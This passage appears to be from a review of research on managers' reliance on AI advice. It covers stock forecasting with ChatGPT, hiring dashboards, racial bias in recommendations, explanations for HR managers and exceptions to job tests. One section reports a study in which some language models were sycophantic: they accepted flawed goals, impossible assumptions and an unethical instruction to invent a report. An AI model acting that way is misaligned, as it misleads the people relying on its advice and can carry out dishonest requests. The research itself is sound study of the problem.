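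The Copenhagen Business School paper *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* attributes this pattern to the clearly defined rules, hierarchies and norms of tight societies. Accountability could be part of the explanation. A manager who knows that her government favours AI can guess what her superiors will accept and may choose accordingly, just as participants in the 1989 accountability experiment shifted towards a listener's known views. But she may also have absorbed the norm so fully that she would follow the AI even if nobody asked her to explain her choice. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare managers who expect to justify their choice with managers who know it will stay private.

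The result also depends on only seven countries, with 172 managers in total, or about 25 per country. Countries with tight and loose cultures may differ in many other ways, such as how much experience managers already have with AI, and adding managers from the same seven countries would not separate those differences from the effect of cultural tightness.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

These experiments gave executives advice on imaginary investments. In an experiment published in Harvard Business Review in 2025, executives instead made forecasts that the researchers could check a month later. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants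 to discuss the question in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

The two groups began with similar expectations. Those who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate.

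Participants who consulted ChatGPT also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, such as $142.75 instead of $143, while those in the discussion group became less likely to do so. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but participants might also have copied precise figures from ChatGPT without feeling any surer of them.

One proposed explanation for the optimism is that ChatGPT encouraged participants to expect Nvidia's steep price rise to continue. A separate study, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), makes this plausible. Returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the language models in that study projected past trends too far into the future. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges for possible returns were too narrow. The ChatGPT version in the Nvidia experiment also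 had no live market data. Executives who moved towards its forecasts may therefore have made errors of commission, by following advice that was wrong.

The finding about accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone forecast the same price on the same day. Suppose both groups had begun with an average forecast of $140. After the consultations, the averages would have been $145.11 for the ChatGPT group and $137.80 for the discussion group. The discussion group's average would have been closer if Nvidia's price had ended the month at $135, and the ChatGPT group's if it had ended at $150, even though everyone's reasoning would have been the same in both cases. Adding a thousand participants would not change this, and the researchers would instead need forecasts for many shares over many months, including some in which prices rose sharply.

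The shift in optimism does not depend on how the price moved, but its cause is uncertain. Discussion gave participants both other people's opinions and an audience. The researchers suggest that people in the discussion groups moderated their views to avoid looking naive, whereas participants who were alone with ChatGPT had nobody to impress. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from social accountability rather than differences between human and AI advice. Adding a third group, in which participants consulted ChatGPT and then defended their own forecasts to colleagues, would help separate the two explanations. It would also test the researchers' recommendation to get a preliminary assessment from AI and then have a team debate it.

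Forecasting a share price a month ahead is not a strategic decision, even when senior people do it, because it has a clear right answer that arrives quickly and the participants did not have to choose a direction for a company. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, used a task closer to strategy in an experiment with 348 people. People who used a language model considered a wider range of factors in a strategic problem, but they thought about them in less depth and were more overloaded with information, and their foresight did not improve.

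### The quality of AI advice at different levels

If AI gave worse advice on strategic decisions than on operational ones, executives would have good reason to follow it less. To examine the advice, Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote ten scenarios for each of the three decision levels. They built three ambiguities into every scenario, drawn from four types: missing context, vague terms, conflicting information and wording with more than one meaning.

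In one strategic scenario, a company has developed an AI companion that users are becoming deeply attached to. The company's constitution forbids features that create psychological dependency, but a new investor wants users to return every day. The launch depends on the outcome of an AI safety summit, which the scenario gives no details about. The product must also achieve "broad market adoption", which nobody has defined.

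The researchers first asked four language models released in 2025 to identify the three types of ambiguity in each scenario. The models received definitions and examples of all four types and had to name exactly three. The task was easier than it sounds, because choosing three types at random would get 75 per cent of the answers right on average. The last column of the table follows from the published scores, since a model could miss at most one type per scenario.

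| Model | Ambiguities correctly identified | Scenarios with all three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 26 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.2% | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 19 of 30 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | 83.3% | 15 of 30 |
| Random guessing | 75.0% | 7 or 8 of 30 |

The models were best at detecting vague terms and conflicting information. They performed worse on wording such as "all new and underperforming channels", which could mean only channels that are both new and underperforming or every channel that is either.

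Three academics with doctorates in business administration then answered clarifying questions about the ambiguities. The researchers used the answers to produce three versions of each scenario, one with three ambiguities, one with a single ambiguity and one with none. The model that had been best at spotting ambiguities recommended a course of action for each version. An automated evaluation scored the recommendations on whether they respected the stated constraints, whether an experienced executive would agree with them, how practical they were and how well the model justified them. People checked a sample of the evaluations.

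Clarification improved the advice at every level, most of all in keeping within constraints, as expected, since a model can more easily keep within a limit that the question states clearly. The experiment is less suited to comparing the quality of advice between levels, because the strategic and operational scenarios also covered different subjects. Nobody carried out the advice, so the scores measure how good it looked to an evaluator.

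Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested the models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They inserted three kinds of flaw into the clarified scenarios. Some contained a goal that made no sense, such as defining broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Others contained an impossible assumption, such as moving half the bottle customers to a new format while keeping all the bottle sales. The rest contained an unethical instruction, such as inventing a report on the cause of a problem to meet a client's deadline.

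The researchers classified a response as sycophantic if the model accepted the flaw in its instructions. They called it a weak challenge if the model pointed out the flaw but still tried to comply, and an explicit challenge if it refused to continue or asked for clarification first. Some models challenged the instructions, while others tended to go along with them.

Sycophancy makes adherence harder to interpret. If a chief executive tells an AI system that she wants to buy a competitor and asks for its advice, a sycophantic system will recommend the purchase. The company's records would show that she followed the AI's recommendation, although the recommendation was based on her own stated preference. This could happen at any level, but it is especially risky in strategy, where it may take years to find out that a decision was bad.

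Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested the models' advice, not whether managers act on it. None of the studies discussed so far varies decision level while holding the task and the person fixed. The executives in the two investment studies made only strategic decisions, and the Zara managers made only operational ones. Comparing Zara's pricing decisions with the choices of Meissner and Keding's executives can't isolate the effect of level, because they differ in too many other ways. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised experiment with 976 managers that compared an AI system designed for strategic decisions with general AI assistance and no AI, so it varied the tool rather than the level.

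A researcher could better isolate the effect of decision level by asking the same managers to make two similar sales forecasts with equally accurate AI advice. The researcher would randomly choose which forecast determined next month's stock order and which determined whether to build a factory. If managers gave the advice less weight when deciding about the factory, the type of forecasting task could not explain the difference. The amount of money at stake still could, so the researcher would also need to include a very expensive stock order and a cheap strategic decision.

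### Seniority and enthusiasm for AI

Executives differ from line managers in rank as well as in the decisions they make. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) studied how rank affects attitudes to AI, using reviews from Glassdoor, where more than 12 million employees have anonymously described the advantages and disadvantages of working for their employer. The researchers estimated each reviewer's rank from their job title. Their strictest comparison was between people in the same firm, year and occupation, such as senior and junior lawyers at one law firm. To measure attitudes, they compared what each reviewer wrote about AI with the tone of the rest of the review, so that a generally positive reviewer would not be counted as enthusiastic about AI.

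Senior employees mentioned AI more often as an advantage of their workplace, and wrote about it more positively. They tended to associate it with business strategy, innovation and productivity. Junior employees wrote about it more negatively, as something to protect themselves against, and associated it with skills, careers and relationships at work. Rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often people mentioned AI as the extent to which AI could do their occupation's tasks did.

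Keum and Wang think that authority helps to explain this gap. Senior managers decide whether to adopt AI and how to use it. They can use it to help with their own work or to replace their subordinates' work, and they benefit either way. Junior employees have much less say, and AI may replace their work. The researchers also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76 per cent of executives believed that employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31 per cent of employees said they were.

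The link between rank and mentions of AI was weaker in occupations that require frequent decisions, which Keum and Wang consider consistent with the current limitations of AI. Their findings may therefore apply less well to people whose main job is to decide, including many executives. Keum and Wang make no causal claims, and employees who choose to write reviews may not be typical of their colleagues.

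Even if senior people like AI more, they may not follow its recommendations more often. The reviews record what people wrote about AI, but not which recommendations they received or what they did with them. An executive may like AI because it lowers costs in another department, yet have enough authority to override it without explaining herself. A junior employee who fears that AI will replace him may follow every recommendation because his employer requires a written reason for each override. Middle managers can also resist the adoption of AI, so a company may not use it much even if its executives are enthusiastic.

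At the insurance company, a director may praise the HR software at every meeting but have no adherence rate, because she never receives a ranked list of applicants. A team manager who complains about the same software on Glassdoor may still always offer the job to the applicant it ranks first.

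## Recruiters screening applicants with AI rankings

If a team manager always offers the job to the top-ranked applicant, her choices don't show whether she read the files. If she doesn't read them, an obvious remedy is to hold her accountable for her choices. When psychologists tested this in flight simulations, accountability led people to check an automated aid more carefully, but the evidence from hiring is less encouraging.

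### Accountability in a flight simulation

In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people flew a simulated flight with an automated aid. In such a task, automation bias means missing a fault that the aid did not flag, or following a wrong instruction that the instruments contradict. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that automation bias fell when participants were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the aid's output more often and made better decisions.

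Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check the aid's recommendations. A participant accountable only for speed would have had a reason to accept whatever the aid proposed. The timing was also favourable, because participants knew before making their decisions that they were accountable.

Kupfer and colleagues also describe a flight simulation study of other remedies. Crews showed as much automation bias as people who worked alone. Participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the aid's output did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

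A recruiter can compare an AI score with an applicant's CV, but has no way to check which applicant will turn out to be the best employee. A pilot, by contrast, can check an aid's advice against instruments that show the state of the aircraft.

### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

To test similar remedies in hiring, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to imagine that they were HR professionals using an AI dashboard. Ninety per cent were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten had any HR experience. The two posts to fill were head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, participants had ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants.

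The dashboard was a mock-up, and the researchers planted three errors in each task. Two applicants' scores were too high, because they lacked an essential requirement for the job. A third applicant's score was too low, because the dashboard had not recognised the academic title "Magister". The opening page listed all ten applicants with their scores, but participants could find the errors only by opening individual applicants' pages. Software recorded how long participants spent on each page and what they clicked, so the researchers could measure checking directly.

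All participants read a short description of the dashboard, and 28 read nothing else. Another 33 also read how AI had produced the scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information. The remaining 32 read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. They also read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

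| Average per participant | General information | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed applicant pages opened, marketing post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed applicant pages opened, branch manager | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, marketing post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, branch manager | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

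The warning about errors had some effect on checking. In the first task, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as the group given general information (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). In the second task, it looked at more transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot and spent longer on them (differences of 0.55 to 0.64 standard deviations). These were only four of the 18 measures of checking. On another, time spent on the applicants' main pages in the first task, the warned group averaged less than the general group (121 seconds compared with 234), although the instructions had no significant effect on time in that task.

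The responsibility group did not check significantly more than the general group on any measure. Neither instruction significantly changed the number of suitable applicants chosen, perhaps because the task was too easy, as every group averaged more than four out of five. Even so, the warned group rated its own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the general group.

Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard summarised. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw a single percentage left the opening page sooner, after 106 seconds compared with 181 in the first task, but they did not check less on the other pages or choose worse applicants.

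### Why a reminder may not be enough

Kupfer and colleagues distinguish responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from accountability. The insurance manager can accept that choosing a team leader is her responsibility and still expect that nobody will ask her about it. Reminding her of her duty doesn't change how much blame she expects, so in the earlier model she would make the same choice. Signing the files without reading them becomes risky if she knows that her director will go through them with her on Friday.

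The responsibility group also expected questions about its reasoning, so the experiment did not test the effect of a reminder alone. But the instructions did not name anyone who would judge the answers, and they attached no reward or punishment to them. This is much weaker accountability than having to convince a superior.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt responsible for the outcome of their decision, whereas earlier research found that performance improves when people are responsible for the process. This is hard to reconcile with an instruction to expect questions about their reasoning. The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. People in an experiment expect to be evaluated anyway, a problem Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also noted, so the general group may have felt almost as accountable as the responsibility group.

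In a check on the instructions, members of the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the general group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law (an average of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64). But only the responsibility group had read about the law, so these answers may show little more than that its members remembered their instructions.

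Both special instructions told participants to verify the scores, but only the warning gave them a reason to expect mistakes. That fits the flight simulation, in which explaining automation bias worked better than a prompt without an explanation. The warning also came with a description of how the AI worked, which may explain part of its effect.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of responsibility. With about 30 people in each group, a difference between two groups had to be around 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In the first task, the responsibility group opened about two more of the detailed pages than the general group did, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. That could be chance or a small real effect.

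*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly analyses the same participants as the first paper, so the two should count as one experiment. They share several authors, describe the same tasks and instructions, and have samples that match in size, average age and fields of study.

Malin and colleagues looked more closely at how participants searched for information. In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant never went beyond the opening page, and all 31 contained at least one error. When participants did look further, they gave more attention to the applicants at the top of the ranking. In the first task, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant more often than any other applicant, and 20 did so in the second.

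Malin and colleagues interpret this as status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an option someone else has already selected. But people often start at the top of any list, and the experiment had no version with the applicants in random order to test for this. Checking the top of the ranking most closely can also be sensible, since two of the three planted errors were inflated scores, but it is a poor way to find a good applicant whom the system has ranked too low.

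Participants who spread their attention evenly across the applicants made better selections. Malin and colleagues found that the instructions did not make this link stronger or weaker. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that warnings lead to more checking, although they consider it a surprising departure. If opening one more CV gives everyone the same extra chance of spotting an error, a warning that persuades people to open more CVs would improve their selections without changing the benefit of each CV.

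The researchers recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order instead of relying on reminders about the rules. They did not test this, but an employer could test it cheaply by randomising the order for half its vacancies.

### Following a biased recommendation

In the dashboard experiment, a careful reader could find an error by reading a single applicant's file. Racial bias is harder to find because it appears only when someone compares applicants. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, presented at an AI ethics conference in 2025) tested whether people correct such a bias when they make the final decision.

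The researchers recruited participants in the United States online and obtained usable data from 528 of them. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three applicants to interview. Two applicants were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had equally good résumés, which indicated race through names and membership of student and community groups. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

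Each participant first chose applicants without AI. Three more scenarios followed in random order, with unbiased, moderately biased and severely biased AI recommendations. The researchers simulated all the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on the rates at which three real language models had favoured White applicants. They reversed this bias for some participants. In the severe version, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for well-paid, high-status jobs such as construction manager or computer systems analyst.

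| Simulated recommendations | Recommendations favouring White applicants | Estimated probability of choosing more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

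Participants showed no clear racial preference without AI, but when the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They slightly resisted severe bias. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

These figures show that people did not correct the bias, but the figures may overstate how strongly people defer to AI. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. Participants also had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other. The results would therefore have shifted a lot even if participants had used the recommendation only to break ties.

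A recruiter who sees only one shortlist also has little evidence of bias. A system that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would choose both White applicants one time in six. Someone who reviewed a hundred shortlists from a biased system would easily see the pattern. Asking one person to examine all the shortlists may therefore uncover more of this kind of bias than asking each recruiter to justify her own.

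Wilson and colleagues also studied the implicit association test, an element of the unconscious-bias training that many employers use. People taking the test sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can, and researchers infer unconscious associations from their reaction times. Some participants took a test on race and social status before they screened résumés, and others took it afterwards. Taking it first increased preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs by about 13 per cent. In the comparison of White and Asian applicants, it reduced preference for Asian applicants for low-status jobs by a similar amount.

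These results only weakly support bias training. The timing of the test had a significant effect when the researchers analysed all the high-status and low-status jobs together, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. There was also no significant interaction between the timing of the test and the AI's recommendations, so the test may have made choices less stereotypical in general without making people less likely to follow a biased system. Participants' scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes.

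### Do people accept bias that suits them?

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found more resistance to a biased system in a study where participants could edit job applicants' scores. Their simulated algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names and photographs 10 points lower than equally qualified German applicants. The published corrections imply that participants removed about four of those 10 points on average, relative to the changes people made to unbiased scores.

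These participants may have corrected more because the task made the bias easier to see. Two applicants with nearly identical careers had visibly different scores, and participants could adjust each score separately. In Wilson and colleagues' study, people saw only a recommendation for or against each applicant and had to make a choice that favoured one group.

Participants could correct a score without recognising discrimination. Of the 130 people who saw biased scores, 54 said that the algorithm favoured Germans, but so did 15 of the 130 who saw unbiased scores, so some of the 54 may have been guessing. Participants who made larger corrections were no more likely to report the bias, perhaps because they were fixing individual scores that looked wrong.

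Such averages could also hide selective adherence to advice that fits people's stereotypes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach took the idea from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general automation bias but did find that participants relied more on an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In hiring, this would make human review harmful to some applicants, because a prejudiced recruiter would correct the system only when it rated them favourably.

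The evidence for this in the German experiment is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of participants' attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of their corrections for two jobs, and only one of the six correlations was significant. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made larger corrections for the manager's job, but the correlation of 0.156 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation. Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time.

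The measure was not well suited to the question either. It added up the size of all corrections regardless of direction, so a participant who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores further would have appeared to resist the algorithm.

Wilson and colleagues provide a better test because they reversed the direction of the bias. Participants followed recommendations of White applicants for high-status jobs about as often as they followed the opposite recommendations. If they had mainly accepted advice that matched stereotypes, they would have followed the first kind and rejected the second. Neither the association test nor participants' stated beliefs about race and status predicted who would follow the AI. Selective adherence may still occur among strongly prejudiced recruiters or in other kinds of decision, but it does not explain the main result.

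### Trusting the expert and following the algorithm

Wilson and colleagues also found that even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor made different choices when they saw them. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants when the AI recommended only applicants from the other racial group than when there was no AI.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, found a similar gap among 694 French professionals who took part in recruitment at their companies. Each read an advertisement for an HR manager and two invented résumés, one clearly better suited to the job. Some received no advice, while others received a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used before or an algorithm sold by a fictional start-up. The recommendation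 was sometimes for the better applicant and sometimes for the weaker one.

The professionals said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. The difference was about as large when the advice was wrong. From these answers alone, one would expect them to follow the expert's mistakes more often than the algorithm's.

Without advice, 35.8 per cent of the professionals ranked the weaker of the two applicants first. The share was 40 per cent when an expert recommended the weaker applicant and 55.4 per cent when an algorithm did. The expert's wrong advice had no significant effect on how participants scored the two résumés. These professionals often followed an AI recommendation to a worse choice, unlike the participants who chose between equally good résumés.

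Correct advice from the algorithm did not noticeably help. Participants rated each résumé on a ten-point scale, and a correct recommendation widened the gap between the two ratings by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. The algorithm therefore did more harm than good in this experiment, but only because the researchers made it recommend the weaker applicant about half the time. Recruiters using a system that was usually right would have fewer mistakes to follow.

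Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux caution that automation bias may not be the only cause. Participants may have assumed that the algorithm had detected something in the résumés that they had missed. The advice also came in different formats, with the expert's opinion presented as excerpts from telephone conversations and the algorithm's as a ranking of applicants by how well they matched the job. People may say they distrust a ranking and still find it hard to ignore when they have to rank the same applicants themselves.

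In an exploratory analysis, more experienced recruiters were more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended the weaker applicant, while more conscientious recruiters were less likely to. This French result gives some reason to doubt Kupfer and colleagues' suggestion that HR professionals might rely on a dashboard less than the students in their study did.

Different conditions may explain why the result also seems to contradict the forecasting experiment by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in which managers corrected a bad AI forecast more than a bad human one when they could blame the adviser. Those managers could inspect five years of the adviser's past forecasts, and a board would question them if they were badly wrong. The French recruiters knew nothing about the algorithm's record and would not have to justify their choice. The prospect of being blamed may make people wary of an algorithm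 they would otherwise follow. Researchers could test this by repeating the résumé task and telling half the recruiters that a superior will review their decisions.

None of these hiring experiments used a working AI system. Kupfer and colleagues and Malin and colleagues used a mock-up, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux invented the vendor and its advice, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach fixed the scores in advance. Wilson and colleagues used real models only to set a realistic level of bias. Simulation let the researchers decide which recommendations were wrong, whereas an employer seldom knows which ones are. But participants could not learn over several months how often the system made mistakes, and they never had to work with the people they chose. Records of hiring managers who overruled a real job test come closer to actual hiring in these respects.

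### Do explanations help HR managers?

If recruiters follow wrong recommendations because they cannot tell where a score came from, an explanation might help them. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a real recruitment dashboard from the vendor's advertising material. The dashboard ranked applicants without showing how, and the top-ranked applicant had a much lower skill match than those below.

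All the managers first assessed the dashboard without an explanation. Then each saw one of three versions that added a different kind:

- Important features showed which factors had influenced the ranking.
- "What if?" explanations described what would have to change for the AI to reach a different result.
- Ranking criteria described in general terms what the model considered important.

The managers rated how trustworthy, clear and useful each version was. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as that the second-ranked person had more suitable skills. Guessing would get 1.67 of the five right on average.

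All three explanations improved the ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on understanding was quite different. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, with managers grouped by how much they said they knew about AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
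|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Showing the ranking criteria on the dashboard made every group's understanding worse, although managers rated the dashboard more highly with them. One possible reason is that a general description of the model made managers think they could answer questions for which the right answer was "you can't tell".

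Only the managers with high AI knowledge who saw the important features understood the dashboard significantly better after an explanation. But they had started with an unusually low score, worse than comparable managers in the other two groups, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that something was unusual about this group. Everyone also saw the unexplained dashboard first, and no group assessed that version twice, so the effect of an explanation is hard to separate from practice or fatigue.

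Before they saw any explanation, the managers who claimed to know the most about AI gave fewer correct answers than those who claimed to know the least. A company that chose people to check AI hiring recommendations based on how much they say they know about AI might therefore choose the wrong people.

Kalff and Simbeck did not measure whether managers followed the rankings, so explanations could still change decisions in either direction. They could also make a decision easier to defend without making it better. Suppose the insurance manager's dashboard lists "ten years of experience" as the main reason for ranking an applicant first, but his CV shows only one year. If her director asks why she chose him, she can repeat the dashboard's reason without opening the CV. Researchers could test for this by planting such errors in a dashboard, telling some managers that a superior will question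 them, and counting how many managers find the errors with and without an explanation.

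## Hiring managers who could overrule a job test

Employers' records of how long hires stay can show how real hiring decisions turned out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li used such records to study HR managers at 15 firms who could overrule a job test. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in 2018.

### The test and its effect on tenure

All 15 firms were hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers had agreed not to name it, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Employees worked alone on a single main task, and few stayed long. Tenure mattered a great deal to these employers because they paid for weeks of training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

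HR managers originally chose applicants using interviews and résumés. The firms then bought an online test from an outside company. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering questions about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and about how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm compared their answers with those of earlier employees whose performance the company knew, and rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). About 48 per cent of applicants scored green, 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged managers to take the colours into account as recommendations, but managers could still hire the person they preferred.

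The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in tenure at a location that had just adopted the test with the change over the same period at locations that had not. This comparison would remove any effect common to all locations, such as people keeping their jobs longer because work was scarce. Across about 266,000 hires at 127 locations, people hired with the help of the test stayed about 26 per cent longer, and their chance of staying a full year was 7.5 percentage points higher.

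This comparison would mislead if firms had introduced the test first at locations where tenure was about to improve anyway. The researchers found no sign of that, since a location's adoption date was not clearly related to its earlier tenure or to the trend in its tenure. But these firms chose to buy the test, and firms that expected less from it might also have gained less.

### Counting exceptions

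Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires an applicant with a lower score while one with a higher score is available and goes without a job. A simple count of exceptions would be unfair to some managers. Someone with 20 posts to fill and only five green applicants has to hire yellows, while someone whose applicants are all green cannot make an exception at all. The researchers therefore divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and the same number of posts:

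exception rate = [hired yellows × unhired greens + hired reds × (unhired greens + unhired yellows)] / maximum possible

Suppose the insurance company tests ten applicants for three call-centre jobs, and four score green, four yellow and two red. The manager would make the most exceptions by hiring both reds and one yellow. Each red would be hired ahead of four greens and three yellows, and the yellow ahead of four greens, which makes 2 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 18 exceptions. The table compares two managers who face these applicants.

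| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 2 green, 1 yellow | 1 green, 1 yellow, 1 red |
| Yellow hired over green | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Red hired over green or yellow | 0 | 1 × (3 + 3) = 6 |
| Total exceptions | 2 | 9 |
| Exception rate | 2/18 = 0.11 | 9/18 = 0.50 |

The formula counts pairs of applicants rather than people, so hiring one yellow counts for more when many greens are left over. In the real data, covering 445 managers and about 3,700 groups of applicants, the average rate was 0.22. Some managers consistently made more exceptions than others.

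### Managers who made more exceptions

People stayed in the job for less time when their manager made more exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants and a similar number of posts to fill. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), the people they hired stayed for about 6 per cent less time. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep new employees about 15 per cent longer than a firm whose managers made many (the 90th percentile).

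Exceptions also reduced the benefit of introducing the test. The test lengthened tenure by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate. The published estimates imply a gain of about 10 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation above average, and about 46 per cent where it was one standard deviation below.

Recruiters in the screening experiments tended to follow bad recommendations too readily, whereas these managers seem to have rejected good ones. One difference is that the managers had interviewed real applicants and could weigh their own impressions against the test's colour rating.

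### Private information or bias

A manager might hire a yellow applicant because the interview revealed something that the test had missed. She might also do it because he supports the same football team, or because she overestimates her ability to read people. Her firm sees the same exception in each case. Hoffman and colleagues built a model to distinguish good reasons from bad ones, in which a manager's benefit from hiring someone is

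(1 − k) × the person's value to the firm + k × the person's other appeal to the manager

The weight k runs from 0 for a manager who wants exactly what the firm wants to 1 for a manager who ignores the firm's interests. It can reflect honest mistakes as well as favouritism. The manager also has private information, an impression of the applicant's value that may be precise or vague.

Private information and bias both lead managers to make more exceptions. A well-informed manager sometimes has evidence strong enough to outweigh the colour, while a biased manager is less influenced by the test because she gives weight to qualities unrelated to the colour. Managers who made more exceptions had worse results. Since good information improves the average hire and bias makes it worse, they should have had better results if they had overruled the test only when they knew better. Bias or error must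 therefore explain at least some of their decisions. The model doesn't separate favouritism from overconfidence, and even a biased manager may have useful information about some applicants.

The researchers had not randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so some managers may have made more because they met unusually weak greens. To check this, the researchers looked at greens whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. These greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when a manager had hired a red, as the greens and yellows who were passed over and started later stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red did. This comparison may overstate how well the test works, because the people who eventually got a job could have been the best of those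 passed over.

The data also don't show who received an offer, only who started work. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the records would wrongly show an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a manager was less likely to run out of greens. The result held, though some of the remaining exceptions could still reflect refused offers.

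### When should a firm allow exceptions?

A firm should let a manager overrule the test if her information improves hiring more than her bias harms it. Suppose the insurance manager makes 20 exceptions a year. When she has noticed something real, the person she hires stays 30 days longer than the green-rated applicant he displaced would have. When she is mistaken or follows a personal preference, he stays 20 days less. If eight exceptions are good, the insurer gains 8 × 30 = 240 days and loses 12 × 20 = 240 days, so the exceptions make no difference overall. It should allow them if more than 40 per cent are good, and otherwise stop them.

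The insurer can apply this without knowing the reason for any particular exception. Under the model, a manager with no useful information should not have discretion unless she is entirely unbiased, in which case she would follow the test anyway. A manager with little bias should have discretion even if her information is only moderately good. The case for discretion is also stronger when the test is weak. The merchants' overrides helped only for car parts with growing sales, and a manager's overrides may similarly be more useful when the job is so new that the test company has few past employees to learn from.

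The results do not prove that a binding rule would have been best for these firms. None of them made managers hire strictly by the test, so nobody observed how such a rule would perform. In the model, the rule means choosing at random among green applicants. Managers who made almost no exceptions still chose which green applicants to hire, and that choice may partly explain their good results. A firm could keep any benefit from this choice by letting managers choose among green applicants and limiting how often they hire others. Hoffman and colleagues mention a cap on exceptions as a possible compromise, and warn that taking discretion away could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones.

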